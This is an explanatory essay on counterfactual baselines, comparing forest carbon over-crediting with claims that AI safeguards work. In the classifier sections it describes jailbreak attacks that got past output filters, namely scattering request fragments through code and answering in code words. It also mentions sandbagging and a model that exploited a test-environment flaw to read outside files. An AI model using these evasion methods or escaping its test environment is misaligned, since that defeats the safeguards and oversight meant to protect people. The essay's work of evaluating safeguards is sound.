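# Counterfactual baselines and additionality in claims that AI safety measures work

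## What a claim of effect compares

A claim that a safety measure works means that things went better with it than they would have without it. Evaluators can observe what happened with the measure, but they have to estimate what would have happened without it, because the same patient or forest cannot go through the same years both with and without an intervention. AI developers now publish many claims that depend on this kind of comparison, for example that a filter stops most attempts at misuse, or that a new model adds little to existing dangers. How much readers should trust such a claim depends largely on how the developer estimated what would have happened without the filter or the model.

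Carbon markets have long gotten such estimates wrong. A carbon credit should stand for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project kept out of the atmosphere, and buyers use it to offset their own emissions. Many credits come from REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) projects, which earn them by slowing the loss of tropical forest. The developer predicts how much forest would disappear without the project, measures how much does disappear, and receives credits for the difference. West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demystifying voluntary carbon credits* that the more "catastrophic" the prediction, the more credits the project can claim.

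An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from causing or assisting harm. Anthropic protects some of its Claude models with classifiers, which monitor conversations and block dangerous material. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company reported that jailbreaks, prompting tricks that draw forbidden answers out of a model, succeeded 86% of the time against a model without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time against a model with them. The drop is 81.6 percentage points, or 95% of the starting figure, so Anthropic wrote that the classifiers had blocked 95% of the attacks. A claim like this takes a figure for what would happen without the measure, subtracts what happened with it, and credits the measure with the difference.

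The counterfactual is what would have happened without the measure. The baseline is the estimate of the counterfactual used to calculate the effect. It may be a forecast, a comparison group or a guess, and it can be wrong. An effect has additionality if it would not have occurred without the measure that gets the credit. *Additionality of Carbon Offsets*, a paper on how carbon registries set baselines, applies this idea to the revenue from selling offsets: an offset should represent a reduction from what the developer would have emitted without that revenue.

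### The arithmetic

Three lines are enough to show where an error can enter:

claimed effect = baseline − observed outcome

true effect = counterfactual − observed outcome

error = claimed effect − true effect = baseline − counterfactual

The claimed effect and the true effect are both calculated from the same observed outcome. If the evaluator has measured that outcome correctly, all the error in the claim comes from the baseline, and monitoring the forest more carefully will not reduce it.

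Suppose a developer predicts that a forest will lose 100 hectares without protection. With protection it loses 40, and the developer claims to have saved 60. If the forest would have lost only 55 without protection, the project saved 15 hectares and claimed four times that. The over-crediting ratio is the claimed effect divided by the effect that independent evidence supports. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) puts the aggregate ratio for 44 forest projects at 10.7.

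The ratio does not measure the baseline error alone. With the same baseline of 100 hectares and the same counterfactual of 55, it changes with how well the project did:

| Observed loss (ha) | Claimed saving (ha) | True saving (ha) | Error (ha) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 45 | 45 | 2 |
| 40 | 60 | 15 | 45 | 4 |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10 |
| 55 | 45 | 0 | 45 | undefined |

A large ratio can therefore come from a greatly exaggerated baseline, or from a modestly exaggerated one if the project did almost nothing. Percentages can mislead in the opposite direction. If 44% of jailbreaks would have succeeded without Anthropic's classifiers, a fall to 4.4% would still be a 90% reduction. That is close to the reported percentage, but the classifiers would have prevented fewer than half as many successful attacks as reported.

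### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Statisticians have a standard notation for the unobserved half of the comparison. Paul Holland set it out in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), building on work by Donald Rubin. A unit *u*, which may be a person, a village or a machine, has two potential outcomes, Y_t(u) if it receives the treatment and Y_c(u) if it receives the control condition. The effect of the treatment on that unit is Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Holland's example is a ten-year-old who spends a year on either a new arithmetic course or the standard one. The child's score at the end of the year is one potential outcome, and nobody can observe the other. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

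The definition also makes every effect relative to a specified alternative. Anthropic's 86% came from a model that lacked the classifiers but still had its safety training, so the 95% reflects what the classifiers added to that training. The same classifiers would have had a different effect if the comparison had been with a model that had no safety training.

Holland described two solutions to the problem. The one he called scientific is to assume that two units are alike, or that one unit behaves the same way each time. People do this when they flick a light switch and conclude that the switch controls the light. The assumption is often excellent, but it is still an assumption, and nobody would trust the inference if the light had been flickering on its own beforehand. The statistical solution is to estimate the average effect over a population, E(Y_t) − E(Y_c), rather than the effect on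 a single unit, using some units that received the treatment and others that did not.

How the units came to be in one group or the other then matters a great deal. If the treatment has the same effect T on every unit, Holland showed, the raw difference between the groups equals

T + [E(Y_c | treated) − E(Y_c | untreated)].

The bracketed term is the difference between what the treated units would have done without treatment and what the untreated units did. For a forest project that uses untreated land as its baseline, this is the difference between the counterfactual and the baseline. The sign is reversed because credits count avoided losses, but the error is the same as in the three lines above. Random assignment makes the term zero on average because assignment doesn't depend on which villages would have lost their trees anyway.

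*Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) studied 121 Ugandan villages, in a sample that J-PAL's *Testing the Effectiveness of Payments for Ecosystem Services* puts at 1,099 landowners. In 60 randomly chosen villages, forest owners could earn 70,000 Ugandan shillings per hectare per year for two years by leaving their forest standing. Tree cover fell by 4.2% in those villages and by 9.1% in the others. The 9.1% is a good baseline because the two groups differed only by chance before the payments began, and chance differences tend to even out over many villages. The payments saved about 4.9 percentage points of tree cover on average.

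No one knows what any one of the 60 villages would have lost without the money. Holland warned that where effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to the unit someone cares about. This is a problem for carbon credits because each project sells credits for its own piece of land.

### Whether anyone can verify a baseline

Some critics think the missing outcome invalidates offsets altogether. Lang (2012), in *Counterfactuals and REDD*, quoted Dan Welch's description of offsets as the result of "deducting what you hope happens from what you guess would have happened". The activist and writer Larry Lohmann argued that because nobody can check a baseline against the thing it estimates, no criterion separates an honest baseline from a bogus one. The word "non-additional" would then have no more meaning than "additional", and Lohmann (2016), in *The Problem is not 'Bad Baselines' but the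 Concept of Counterfactual Baselines*, concluded that critics who reject a project as non-additional are talking nonsense. REDD-Monitor's *The problem is not 'bad baselines' but the concept of counterfactual baselines* reproduces a fuller exchange, in which he criticized Coline Seyller and colleagues, who had studied two projects in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Madagascar. He objected that they called the baselines "untestable guesses" but also wrote that baselines could be inflated, which implies that there is a correct size.

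Lohmann has found a real inconsistency, but his own position is hard to hold consistently. If he is right, the finding that forest projects over-claimed is as empty as the claims themselves, and nobody could say that an AI safeguard had failed, either. He also departs from it himself when he infers that offsets taken together must be making climate change worse, because that compares the actual world with one that has no offsets. Read charitably, he means that each offset permits a definite emission in exchange for a reduction that nobody can confirm. But a reduction that can't be confirmed in a single case may still exist, and may show up in an average over many cases.

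Some statisticians are also suspicious of counterfactuals but do not draw Lohmann's conclusion. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, agreed that nobody can observe them or test assumptions about them, but argued that inference about the likely effects of a treatment does not need them. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Causal modelling without introducing counterfactuals or abstract distributions*, recast causal inference as predicting what a finite population will do under each treatment, using only assumptions that can be tested. On this approach, "the project saved 15 hectares" becomes something like "forests of this kind lose 55 hectares without a project and 40 with one". Data from other forests can show that claim to be false, but the claim no longer covers what would have happened to this particular forest.

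Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this sort in *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*. They picked 27 tropical sites that resembled REDD+ projects but had none, and pretended that a project had begun at each in 2011. Because there was no project, the forest loss that followed was the counterfactual, and they could score how well different baseline methods matched it, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Three kinds of ex ante baseline, which forecast the loss from information available before the start date, scored 0.13, 0.50 and 0.51. The lowest-scoring one assumed that each site would keep losing forest at its past rate. An ex post estimate, which tracked similar land elsewhere over the same decade, scored 0.85.

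So evidence can separate better baselines from worse ones, and Lohmann is wrong to conclude that, because nobody can observe a baseline, nothing counts for or against it. But he is partly right, because a method that does well across many sites can still be badly wrong about one. Even the best method missed by 0.48 percentage points of forest a year on average, while Swinfield and colleagues found a median loss of only 0.26% a year inside 36 real projects.

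Tests on placebo sites are also incomplete, because nobody chose those sites for protection. Certifiers object that real projects go where local threats are worst, and that satellite comparisons miss those threats and so understate what the projects achieved. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, calculated how strong such hidden threats would have to be to explain the difference between claimed and estimated savings. For many of the projects, they would have to be "implausibly strong", according to the University of Oxford's summary of the study. An objector therefore has to identify a threat that strong, though the result doesn't prove that none exists.

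A newer sceptical argument accepts statistical methods but doubts that they work well for forests. REDD-Monitor's *New research shows that social-ecological complexity creates "high levels of uncertainty"* describes a study by Pushpendra Rana, Forrest Fleischman and Amit Sharma of one project in Brazil and one in India. They found that roads, livestock and the number of farms changed the Brazilian project's effect in ways that would be hard to predict, and that the uncertainty around any estimate was wide. They conclude that climate policy should not rest on such uncertain attributions. The argument seems strong for offsets, because a buyer emits a definite tonne against each credit. It is weaker when the question is whether a measure helps at all, or helps enough to justify its cost, because a wide range of estimates may still lie entirely above zero.

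### Where the parallel with forests stops

A safeguard claim resembles a carbon credit in form, but the two differ in two ways. A tester can run an AI model with a safeguard, switch the safeguard off and run it again on the same prompt. This is Holland's scientific solution under nearly ideal conditions. It requires that the timing of the test not affect the response and that the first run not affect the second. A model with fixed weights that starts each conversation afresh comes close to meeting both requirements. Its answers vary somewhat by chance, so testers repeat the prompt and compare rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's newer classifiers, uses such a comparison to define harm, counting a response as harmful if it meets at least half as many grading criteria as the response of a model without safeguards.

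Testers do not always use this advantage. When Cunningham and colleagues compared a new classifier with the previous system, the new one guarded Claude Opus 4 and the old one guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. They argue in a footnote that this difference mattered little, because the strength of the classifier mostly determines the strength of the whole system. They may well be right. Forest evaluators have to rely on assumptions like this, but the testers could have avoided it by putting both classifiers on the same model.

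Switching a safeguard off also shows only what the model would have written, not what the person asking would have done next, perhaps with a different tool. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when by assumption no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak rates zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, and Anthropic says the rating changes "because the baseline moved".

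The parallel is also imperfect because the subjects of an AI test can react to it. Trees do not, although the people who fell them may move to the next valley. This is displacement, which carbon markets call leakage. Attackers study a defence and change their methods. After Anthropic had built its first classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found two families of attack that got past them. In one, the attacker scatters fragments of a harmful request through something innocent, such as computer code, and has the model reassemble them. In the other, the model answers in code words, so a filter that checks only the answer does not detect the harm. The 4.4% success rate was for the attacks in the original test, and attackers had good reason to switch to others.

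The likely source of error is therefore different for AI safeguards than for forests. Satellites record a forest's observed loss fairly well, so the doubt lies in the baseline. A safeguard tester can produce a baseline for the model's output at will, but observes the outcome in a test, when the outcome that matters is the one in use. The arithmetic above assumed that the outcome was measured correctly, and for AI safeguards that assumption may be weaker than the one about the baseline.

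Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may add to the problem. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, comparing runs with and without the safeguard will not reveal this, because both runs are tests. There is little evidence on current models. Anthropic has reported that its monitoring found no sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. It also reported that an outside tester saw its model Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in the test environment to read files outside it, an incident the company rated as low in severity. The incident shows that a model does not always stay inside its test environment, but it does not show that the model knew it was being tested. The absence of detected sandbagging is somewhat reassuring, but the monitoring would also have found none if a model had hidden it well.

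## How forest carbon baselines were inflated

Verra runs the largest certification scheme for voluntary offsets, and most REDD+ projects sold their credits under rules it approved. Under those rules, developers drew up their own baselines, and a higher baseline earned them more money. Researchers call these projects the first generation because Verra has begun to replace the rules.

### From past clearing to credits

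To set a baseline, the developer chose a reference area, a larger tract where people had been clearing trees, and measured how fast it had lost forest over the previous decade or so. The project's own land could not supply this rate because the rules required it to be fully forested on the start date, and such land has little recent clearing to extrapolate. The developer then projected the reference area's loss into the future and assigned a share of it to the project as its baseline. An outside auditor checked the baseline, and Verra registered the project.

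Some years later the developer measured the loss inside the project and subtracted it from the baseline. After a second audit, Verra issued credits for the difference.

Verra calls this ex post crediting because it issues credits only after the developer has measured the actual forest loss. But the baseline was still an ex ante forecast, and it tended to stay fixed for ten years, even if crop prices or law enforcement changed. Brazil's forests were disappearing quickly before 2004, and new government policies then cut the loss sharply until 2012. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, argue that Brazilian projects with baselines from the earlier years probably received credits for some of the reduction those policies had caused.

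Developers could choose among four approved methods, all of which left them a lot of freedom. Two required the reference area's exposure to the causes of deforestation to be within 10% of the range found in the project. A third allowed 20%, and the fourth set no limit. One project in the Democratic Republic of Congo used a reference area about 650 km away that was apparently more populated and closer to large markets than the project area.

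The forecast could be an average of past loss, a straight line or a curve. One method fitted a logistic curve, in which the share of forest lost by year *t* is 1/(1 + e^−μ(t)), with μ rising over time. This curve steepens until its midpoint, so if a project starts on the lower half, its baseline predicts that forest loss will speed up in the first years. The method could also make predicted loss jump in the year the project began, purely because of how it counted time.

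The two most popular methods also ranked every patch of the reference region by its risk of clearing, using roads, slopes, rivers and similar features, and then assigned the predicted loss to the riskiest patches first. Only the loss assigned to patches inside the project's boundary counted towards its baseline, so the baseline depended heavily on the ranking. Developers had to test the risk map against past clearing, using a score from 0% for no overlap to 100% for a perfect match. Early versions of the rules required a score of at least 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the landscape, but later versions set a much lower minimum. In a review of nine projects, all of which had passed their audits, the best map scored 11.7% and three scored below 1%.

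### Seven baselines for one forest

West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, tested how much this freedom could change a baseline. They built seven baselines for each of four real projects, using all four approved methods and varying some of the permitted options. The figures are hectares of predicted forest loss from the project's start until 2017, 2018 or 2020.

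| Project | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven | Highest ÷ lowest | Developer's own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 363 | 8,713 | 24 | 4,547 |
| Peru | 3,092 | 77,943 | 25 | 26,528 |
| DR Congo | 11,271 | 60,512 | 5.4 | 66,896 |
| Colombia | 931 | 3,166 | 3.4 | 8,735 |

On average, the highest baseline for a project was more than 14 times the lowest. For the Brazilian project, most of the spread came from the choice of software for drawing the risk map. Under the same approved method, one algorithm gave a baseline of 320 hectares over the first five years, and another gave 8,713.

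Disagreement on this scale shows that the methods were unreliable, but not that their baselines were too high. If each method had been as likely to err low as high, and developers had picked among them at random, the errors would have largely cancelled over many projects. But a developer who can compare several defensible baselines, and who is paid by the credit, has a reason to pick a high one. Even unbiased methods then yield inflated claims. The certifier had little reason to object, since it also earned more when it issued more credits. Of the 28 alternative baselines, 23 were lower than the one the developer had used, and in Congo and Colombia the developer's figure exceeded all seven alternatives.

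These comparisons are approximate. West and colleagues simplified some steps and used different forest data in places. For the Congolese project, they replaced the distant reference area with nearby land and worked out the official baseline from the project's carbon figures. Carbon Market Watch, an advocacy group, funded the work. The spread among the seven baselines is more reliable than the gap between them and the official baseline, because the same team built all seven from the same data for each forest.

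The placebo test described earlier, in which researchers pretended that projects had begun at 27 untouched sites, supports the idea that developers' choices caused much of the inflation. Rau and colleagues had no credits to sell, and all three of their forecasting methods underestimated forest loss on average, by between 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points of forest a year. However, their methods all used past averages, whereas some developers extrapolated a rising trend. The simplest method, which extended each site's own past rate, also became less accurate over longer periods, with its score falling from about 0.7 over the first year to 0.13 over the full ten.

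### Building the comparison afterwards

Independent evaluators wait until the project has run for some years, then compare its land with similar land that had no project. They choose the comparison land using only information from before the start date, so the result can't influence the choice. If the price of beef rises during the project, clearing should increase on both kinds of land, so the comparison accounts for the rise in a way that a forecast cannot.

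Matching pairs small pieces of project land with small pieces of other land. In the version that Swinfield and colleagues used, each piece is a satellite pixel of 0.09 hectares. Its partner must lie in the same country and the same type of ecosystem, and must have had the same forest status at the start, five years earlier and ten years earlier. From the pixels that qualify, a program picks the one most similar in slope, elevation, travel time and surrounding forest cover. The researchers then check that the two groups resemble each other overall. For each characteristic they calculate

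(mean of controls − mean of project) ÷ typical spread,

and throw out any set of pairs in which the result falls outside the range from −0.25 to 0.25. They repeat the exercise 100 times with different random samples and average the results. The loss among the partners is the estimate of the counterfactual.

Synthetic control compares whole areas. There may be no single area that closely resembles the project, so the evaluator blends several, weighted so that the blend matches the project's past forest loss. Suppose the project area was losing 12 hectares a year before the project began, while area A lost 8 and area B lost 20. A blend of two-thirds A and one-third B also loses 12. After the start date, A loses 10 hectares a year and B loses 40, so the blend loses 20. If the project area loses 15, the project has saved 5 hectares a year. Real applications match several years of history and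 other characteristics. Evaluators often leave out the last few years before the start date when choosing the weights, then check that the blend predicts the project area's loss in those years.

Both methods assume that land which looked alike before the project would have gone on behaving alike without it.

### How far the claims exceeded the evidence

Thales West and colleagues published a synthetic-control study of 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon in 2020. By Verra's count, the study found less deforestation or degradation than expected in four of them. In 2023, they extended the method to 26 sites in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. They found evidence of a real reduction in deforestation at six sites in the preprint and eight in the published version. For the 18 projects where they could compare credits, developers had forecast up to 89 million by 2020, while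 the synthetic controls supported about 5.5 million, or 6%. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions, almost three times the supported number.

A largely separate team, Tang and colleagues, published *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* in 2025. It covered 52 projects in 14 countries, divided into 66 units. According to iDiv, the German research centre where one of the authors works, 32% of the units lost significantly less forest than their synthetic controls and 17% lost more. Only 19% of the projects met their reported targets. In Colombia, most projects had claimed a risk of deforestation more than ten times the study's estimate. For the 48 projects with credit data, Verra had issued up to 228 million credits by the end of 2022, of which about 35 million probably represented real reductions.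 The study put the supported share of tradable credits at 13.2%. (35 million is 15% of 228 million, so the percentage must rest on a somewhat different total.)

The broadest assessment, by Swinfield and colleagues (2026), combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. In 36 of the projects, the average estimate showed less deforestation than in the controls, although the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. The other eight lost more forest than their controls, one of them by a statistically significant margin. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru saved more forest than they claimed.

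The overall over-crediting ratio, which pools all the projects and so reflects their total effect on the atmosphere, is 10.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 26.5. The average of the individual projects' ratios is much lower, at 4.1, and is roughly what a buyer who picked one of these projects at random faced. Large projects explain part of the difference, because they dominate the total but count only once each in the average. Without the nine biggest issuers, the overall ratio falls to about 4.0. The average also understates over-crediting in one respect, because it excludes projects that saved nothing. A project that claimed 900 hectares and saved none has no defined ratio, but its 900 hectares remain in the total.

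The six evaluations are independent of the developers but less independent of each other. West led two of them and Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño led two more. Both are among Swinfield's co-authors, some of whom developed the method used in a fifth. Three of the six used the same satellite dataset. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six unconnected teams would be, which makes the similar result from Tang's group more valuable.

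### Where the excess came from

Swinfield and colleagues had enough data on 17 projects to trace how the independent estimate differed from the certified claim. They started with the independent estimate and replaced its components one at a time with the developers' own. The figures are medians, in percent of the forest saved each year.

| What the estimate uses | Saved (% a year) | Share of the gap |
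|---|---|---|
| Matched controls and independent satellite data | 0.18 | |
| The developer's figure for loss inside the project | 0.20 | +2% |
| The developer's reference area instead of matched controls | 0.64 | +57% |
| A correction for the developer's maps of the reference area | 0.35 | −37% |
| The developer's forecast, giving the certified claim | 0.95 | +78% |

The total gap is 0.77 percentage points (0.95 − 0.18). Replacing the matched controls with the reference area adds 0.44, or 57% of the gap, and the forecast adds 0.60, or 78%. The shares total 135% because the step between them lowers the figure. Inside the projects, the developers' maps detected only 58% as much loss as the independent satellite data. If their maps of the reference areas missed clearing at the same rate, the developers started with a lower figure for past loss than the satellite data would have given them, which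 made their baselines smaller. The forecast then raised the figure to 0.95 from 0.35 instead of from 0.64.

Nobody measured that correction in the reference areas, because project documents did not report the loss there. The researchers assumed that the ratio inside the projects also held outside them. Without the correction, the forecast accounts for 0.31 points, or 40% of the gap. A safer estimate is that forecasting contributed between 40% and 78%. Even that share is what remains after subtracting the other steps, so it includes anything those steps failed to capture.

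The sample included only seventeen projects, and most of the separate steps were not statistically significant. Reference areas lost 0.69% of their forest a year and matched controls lost 0.41%, but a difference of that size could have arisen by chance (p = 0.11). According to the paper's methods section, the first rate also comes from the years before the projects and the second from the years during them, so the 57% may include some change over time as well as a difference between places. The evidence is much stronger for the total gap (p = 0.002) and for the finding that the reference areas were less forested and easier to reach than the projects. Accessibility matters because people tend to clear the forest they can reach. For one project in Peru, the average travel time was 13.8 hours in the reference area and 25.5 hours in the adjacent project area.

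One comparison in these figures doesn't depend on how the researchers divided up the gap. The matched controls lost 0.41% of their forest a year, so a project that faced the same pressure could have saved at most 0.41% a year, even by stopping all clearing, but the median claim was 0.95%.

### The case for the projects

Verra and several remote-sensing scientists attacked the 2023 study soon after it appeared, and some of their criticisms were good ones. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, began with the satellite data. The dataset that West's team used misses some clearing and also reports some where none occurred. If an area *A* truly loses *D* hectares, and the satellites catch a share R_d of real clearing and wrongly flag a share R_f of intact forest, then

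measured loss = R_d·D + R_f·(A − D).

When we subtract the measured clearing in a project area from that in an area of the same size without a project, the terms in *A* cancel. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (R_d − R_f), so any saving looks smaller than it is. For drier African woodland, one study estimated R_d at 0.19 and R_f at 0.08, which means a project that stopped all clearing there would appear to have stopped 11% of it. One of West's regional analyses had put the African projects' average effect at about 16% of their claimed baseline. With these error rates, the real figure could be over 100%. In wet tropical forest, where the data are much better, the understatement is about 17%.

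Mitchard and colleagues also objected to the comparison areas. West's team drew them from anywhere in the same country, which for some projects in Peru and Colombia meant the other side of the Andes. For one project in Congolese rainforest, three of the four areas used for comparison were savanna woodland, and the fourth was over 600 km away. The whole project lay inside a logging concession that it was meant to keep inactive, but none of the comparison land was in a logging concession. West's team also left out distance to roads, which a large review had ranked as the most important influence on deforestation.

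West's team had checked its blends of comparison areas against the last years before each project and passed most of them. But the test allowed an error of up to 0.5% of the project's area, and ten of the project areas had lost less forest than that in total before their projects began. Mitchard's team applied two stricter tests, and 24 of 30 blends failed at least one. The team also removed a filter that favoured comparison areas with similar clearing nearby, which flipped the sign of the result for seven projects. One of these was a Colombian project that had issued about a third of the 18 projects' credits, the most in the sample. It went from 7,000 hectares less forest loss than its blend to 2,500 hectares more.

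Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) makes a more general objection. A synthetic control is also an unobservable counterfactual, and it also depends on choices that a researcher could make to get a convenient answer. Two projects were each compared with a single area, and Verra questioned why one distant circle on a map should be a better guide than a reference region chosen by people with local knowledge. Evaluators also disagreed with each other. Verra compared West's 2020 results with those of a 2022 matching study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues for the same 12 Brazilian projects. West found an improvement in four, the matching study found less deforestation in 11, and the two fully agreed on only five. Across all 40 of its projects, the matching study found that deforestation had fallen by 47%.

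Several of these points should lower confidence in the 2023 study's verdict on any particular project, but the corrections that can be applied still leave most of the credits unsupported. The rebuttal identified two calculation errors. In one, the study had compared the estimated savings with the credits that developers had forecast instead of the smaller number that Verra issued. Correcting both errors raised the supported share from 6.1% to 9.8%. Dividing by 0.83 to allow for satellite errors in wet forest brings it to about 12%. Crediting the big Colombian project with all 7,000 hectares from the more favourable run, at the 332 tonnes per hectare that its own documents imply, raises the share from 9.8% to about 13%, or roughly 16% with the satellite allowance. The much larger African correction cannot be applied this way because the project-level results showed no savings in the African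 projects to multiply, although data that poor could have hidden a real effect.

Swinfield and colleagues then tested the claim that global satellite data detect less clearing than local maps do, using a different global dataset from the one West's team used in 2023. Across 36 projects, the median loss was 0.26% a year in the global dataset and 0.17% in the developers' own maps. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only lasting clearing and included degraded forest. Neither result fits the claim, but the test covered only land inside the projects, and the claim could still hold for the dataset West's team used.

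The two Brazilian studies disagree about whether projects helped, but a project can help a great deal and still claim more than it saved. In the 2022 matching study, project land lost about 0.2% of its forest a year and the controls lost about 0.4%, so the projects roughly halved the loss. That saved only about 0.2% of their forest a year, and many developers had claimed several times as much. Verra itself notes that the study did not compare its results with the registered baselines.

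*The REDD controversy*, a reply from the carbon credit rating company Calyx Global, argues that avoided deforestation is always inferred from a baseline, so errors in satellite data can't show whether the baseline was reasonable. For one project in the dispute, the yearly rate of deforestation had risen by at most 20% in the six years before the project started, but its baseline rose by between 100% and 300% every year.

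Both sides had competing interests. Five of the rebuttal's authors worked for Space Intelligence, which sells data to forest projects, and another was an unpaid adviser to Verra. Several of Swinfield's co-authors help run a charity that promotes their method of ex post assessment.

### Threats that satellites cannot see

The hardest objection to answer is the certifiers' claim that projects face local threats that satellites miss. If a developer knows about a planned road or a land dispute that no global dataset records, the matched land may be at lower risk of deforestation than the project, and better matching on the measured characteristics would not correct for this difference.

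In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues used a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong unobserved confounders would have to be to explain the over-crediting. This method does not require identifying the confounders.

A hidden threat can distort the comparison only if it is linked both to where projects are and to how much forest disappears. In a simple linear model, the bias is the product of the two links:

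bias = γ × δ

Here δ is how much more common the threat is on project land than on control land that otherwise looks the same, and γ is how much extra clearing the threat causes. There is no bias if the threat is equally common on both kinds of land (δ = 0) or if it causes no extra clearing (γ = 0), even when developers seek out land that has it.

The medians from the 17 projects give a sense of scale, although this analysis used different figures. To close the gap between 0.18% and 0.95%, γ × δ would have to equal 0.77 percentage points a year. Suppose that planned roads threatened 30% of project land and only 10% of the matched land, so that δ is 0.2. Threatened land would then have to lose an extra 3.85 percentage points a year, whereas the matched controls lost 0.41% a year from all causes together. If the threat covered all of the project land and none of the controls, an extra 0.77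 points would be enough, but that is still nearly twice the controls' total rate of loss. The threat would also have to be unrelated to slope, access, past clearing and everything else in the match.

To judge whether a hidden threat was plausible, the researchers compared the strength it would need with that of accessibility, one of the strongest known drivers of deforestation. Swinfield and colleagues report that hidden threats would have to be several times stronger than the most influential characteristics the evaluators had measured. According to the University of Oxford summary, some projects deserved more credit than they received.

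Evaluators measure accessibility by rough proxies, such as distance to the nearest town or, in the matching by Swinfield and colleagues, travel time to a healthcare facility in 2019. Neither shows exactly how easily someone could get timber or cattle to market when a project began, and such crude measures make the influence of accessibility look weaker than it is. A threat several times stronger than measured accessibility may therefore be less extreme than it sounds, because the proxies miss part of the true access to markets. The authors conclude only that local threats are unlikely to account *fully* for the over-crediting, so those threats may still account for some of it.

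Hidden differences could also favour the projects. Conservation schemes have often ended up on remote land that few people wanted to clear. If evaluators did not fully account for that remoteness, their control sites faced a higher risk of clearing than the projects did, and the estimated savings are too high. The estimates would also be too high if a project displaced clearing onto control land. On the placebo sites, the ex post method overestimated forest loss by about 0.3 percentage points a year on average. An error of that kind would make real projects look better than they were, and it is larger than the 0.18% that the median project in the group of 17 appeared to save. The evidence that developers claimed too much is therefore stronger than the evidence that a typical project saved any forest.

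## Credit for what would have happened anyway

Much of the excess in forest credits came from developers who could choose their own baselines. But a programme can also issue credits without protecting any extra forest even when every applicant is honest, because it has little control over who applies. Payment for leaving trees standing appeals most to owners who never meant to cut them, since they give up nothing to earn it. Economists call this adverse selection. The people who give up least by accepting an offer are often the ones whose participation is worth least to the buyer.

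California's forest offset rules, for example, often set a project's baseline at the average carbon per hectare for that type of forest in the region. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 90 projects under these rules. For decades before the projects began, owners had logged the enrolled land less than the land used to calculate the average. They could therefore earn credits for the carbon above the baseline without changing how they managed their forests.

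### Who takes the money

Suppose a programme pays farmers to stop growing crops on a field. One hundred farmers have poor land and would leave it fallow anyway, so joining costs them only $10 in paperwork. Another hundred would plant without the programme, and the profits they would give up by joining are spread evenly between $20 and $120.

| Payment per field | Fields enrolled | Fields that would have grown crops | Additional share |
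|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| $50 | 130 | 30 | 23% |
| $80 | 160 | 60 | 38% |

At the lowest price, the programme gets no extra conservation. In an offset market, neither the seller nor the buyer has much reason to fix this. Salzman and Weisbach point out in *The Additionality Double Standard* that a seller who changes nothing can charge less, and a buyer who only needs the certificate may be glad to pay less.

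Aspelund and Russo (2024), in *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets*, measured the problem in the Conservation Reserve Program. Through this scheme, the US Department of Agriculture pays landowners up to $1.8 billion a year to take cropland out of production for ten years at a time. Landowners bid for contracts, and the department scores the bids and accepts those above a cutoff. A landowner who just missed the cutoff should be much like one who just cleared it, so the near-losers show what the near-winners would have done without a contract. This method is called regression discontinuity, and here it gives

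additional share = fall in cropped land at the cutoff ÷ rise in contracted land at the cutoff.

If clearing the cutoff put 80 more acres under contract but took only 20 more out of crops, the additional share would be 25%. Using satellite data, Aspelund and Russo found about the same share, with three of four landowners at the margin conserving the land even without a contract. The estimate applies to bidders near the cutoff, and those far above it may differ.

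The researchers also tested directly for adverse selection. Rejected bidders had no contract, so satellites could record how they used their land without one. Landowners who had asked for less money were more likely to leave the land uncropped anyway, even after controlling for observed characteristics such as soil productivity.

The programme still seems worth having. Aspelund and Russo estimate that each auction produces $126 million more in social benefit than no programme would, though this is only 15% of what an ideal choice of landowners could achieve. A scoring rule that favoured bidders whose land use was likely to change would add $284 million. Paying someone who would have conserved anyway costs taxpayers money, but most of that money is a transfer to the landowner and uses up few real resources.

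### Wind farms that needed no help

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism let rich countries meet part of their emissions targets by paying for reductions in poorer ones. A wind developer usually had to show that a project's expected return would fall short of a benchmark without revenue from selling emissions credits, but would reach it with that revenue. The developer supplied the figures, and officials often had no way to check them.

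Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, found a way to test whether projects would have gone ahead anyway that didn't require estimating profits. They took data on 1,346 Indian wind farms, 476 of which had registered for credits, and looked for pairs in the same state and year. If the farm with credits was larger, windier and closer to a grid connection than one built without them, it was presumably more profitable, and so would very likely have been built anyway.

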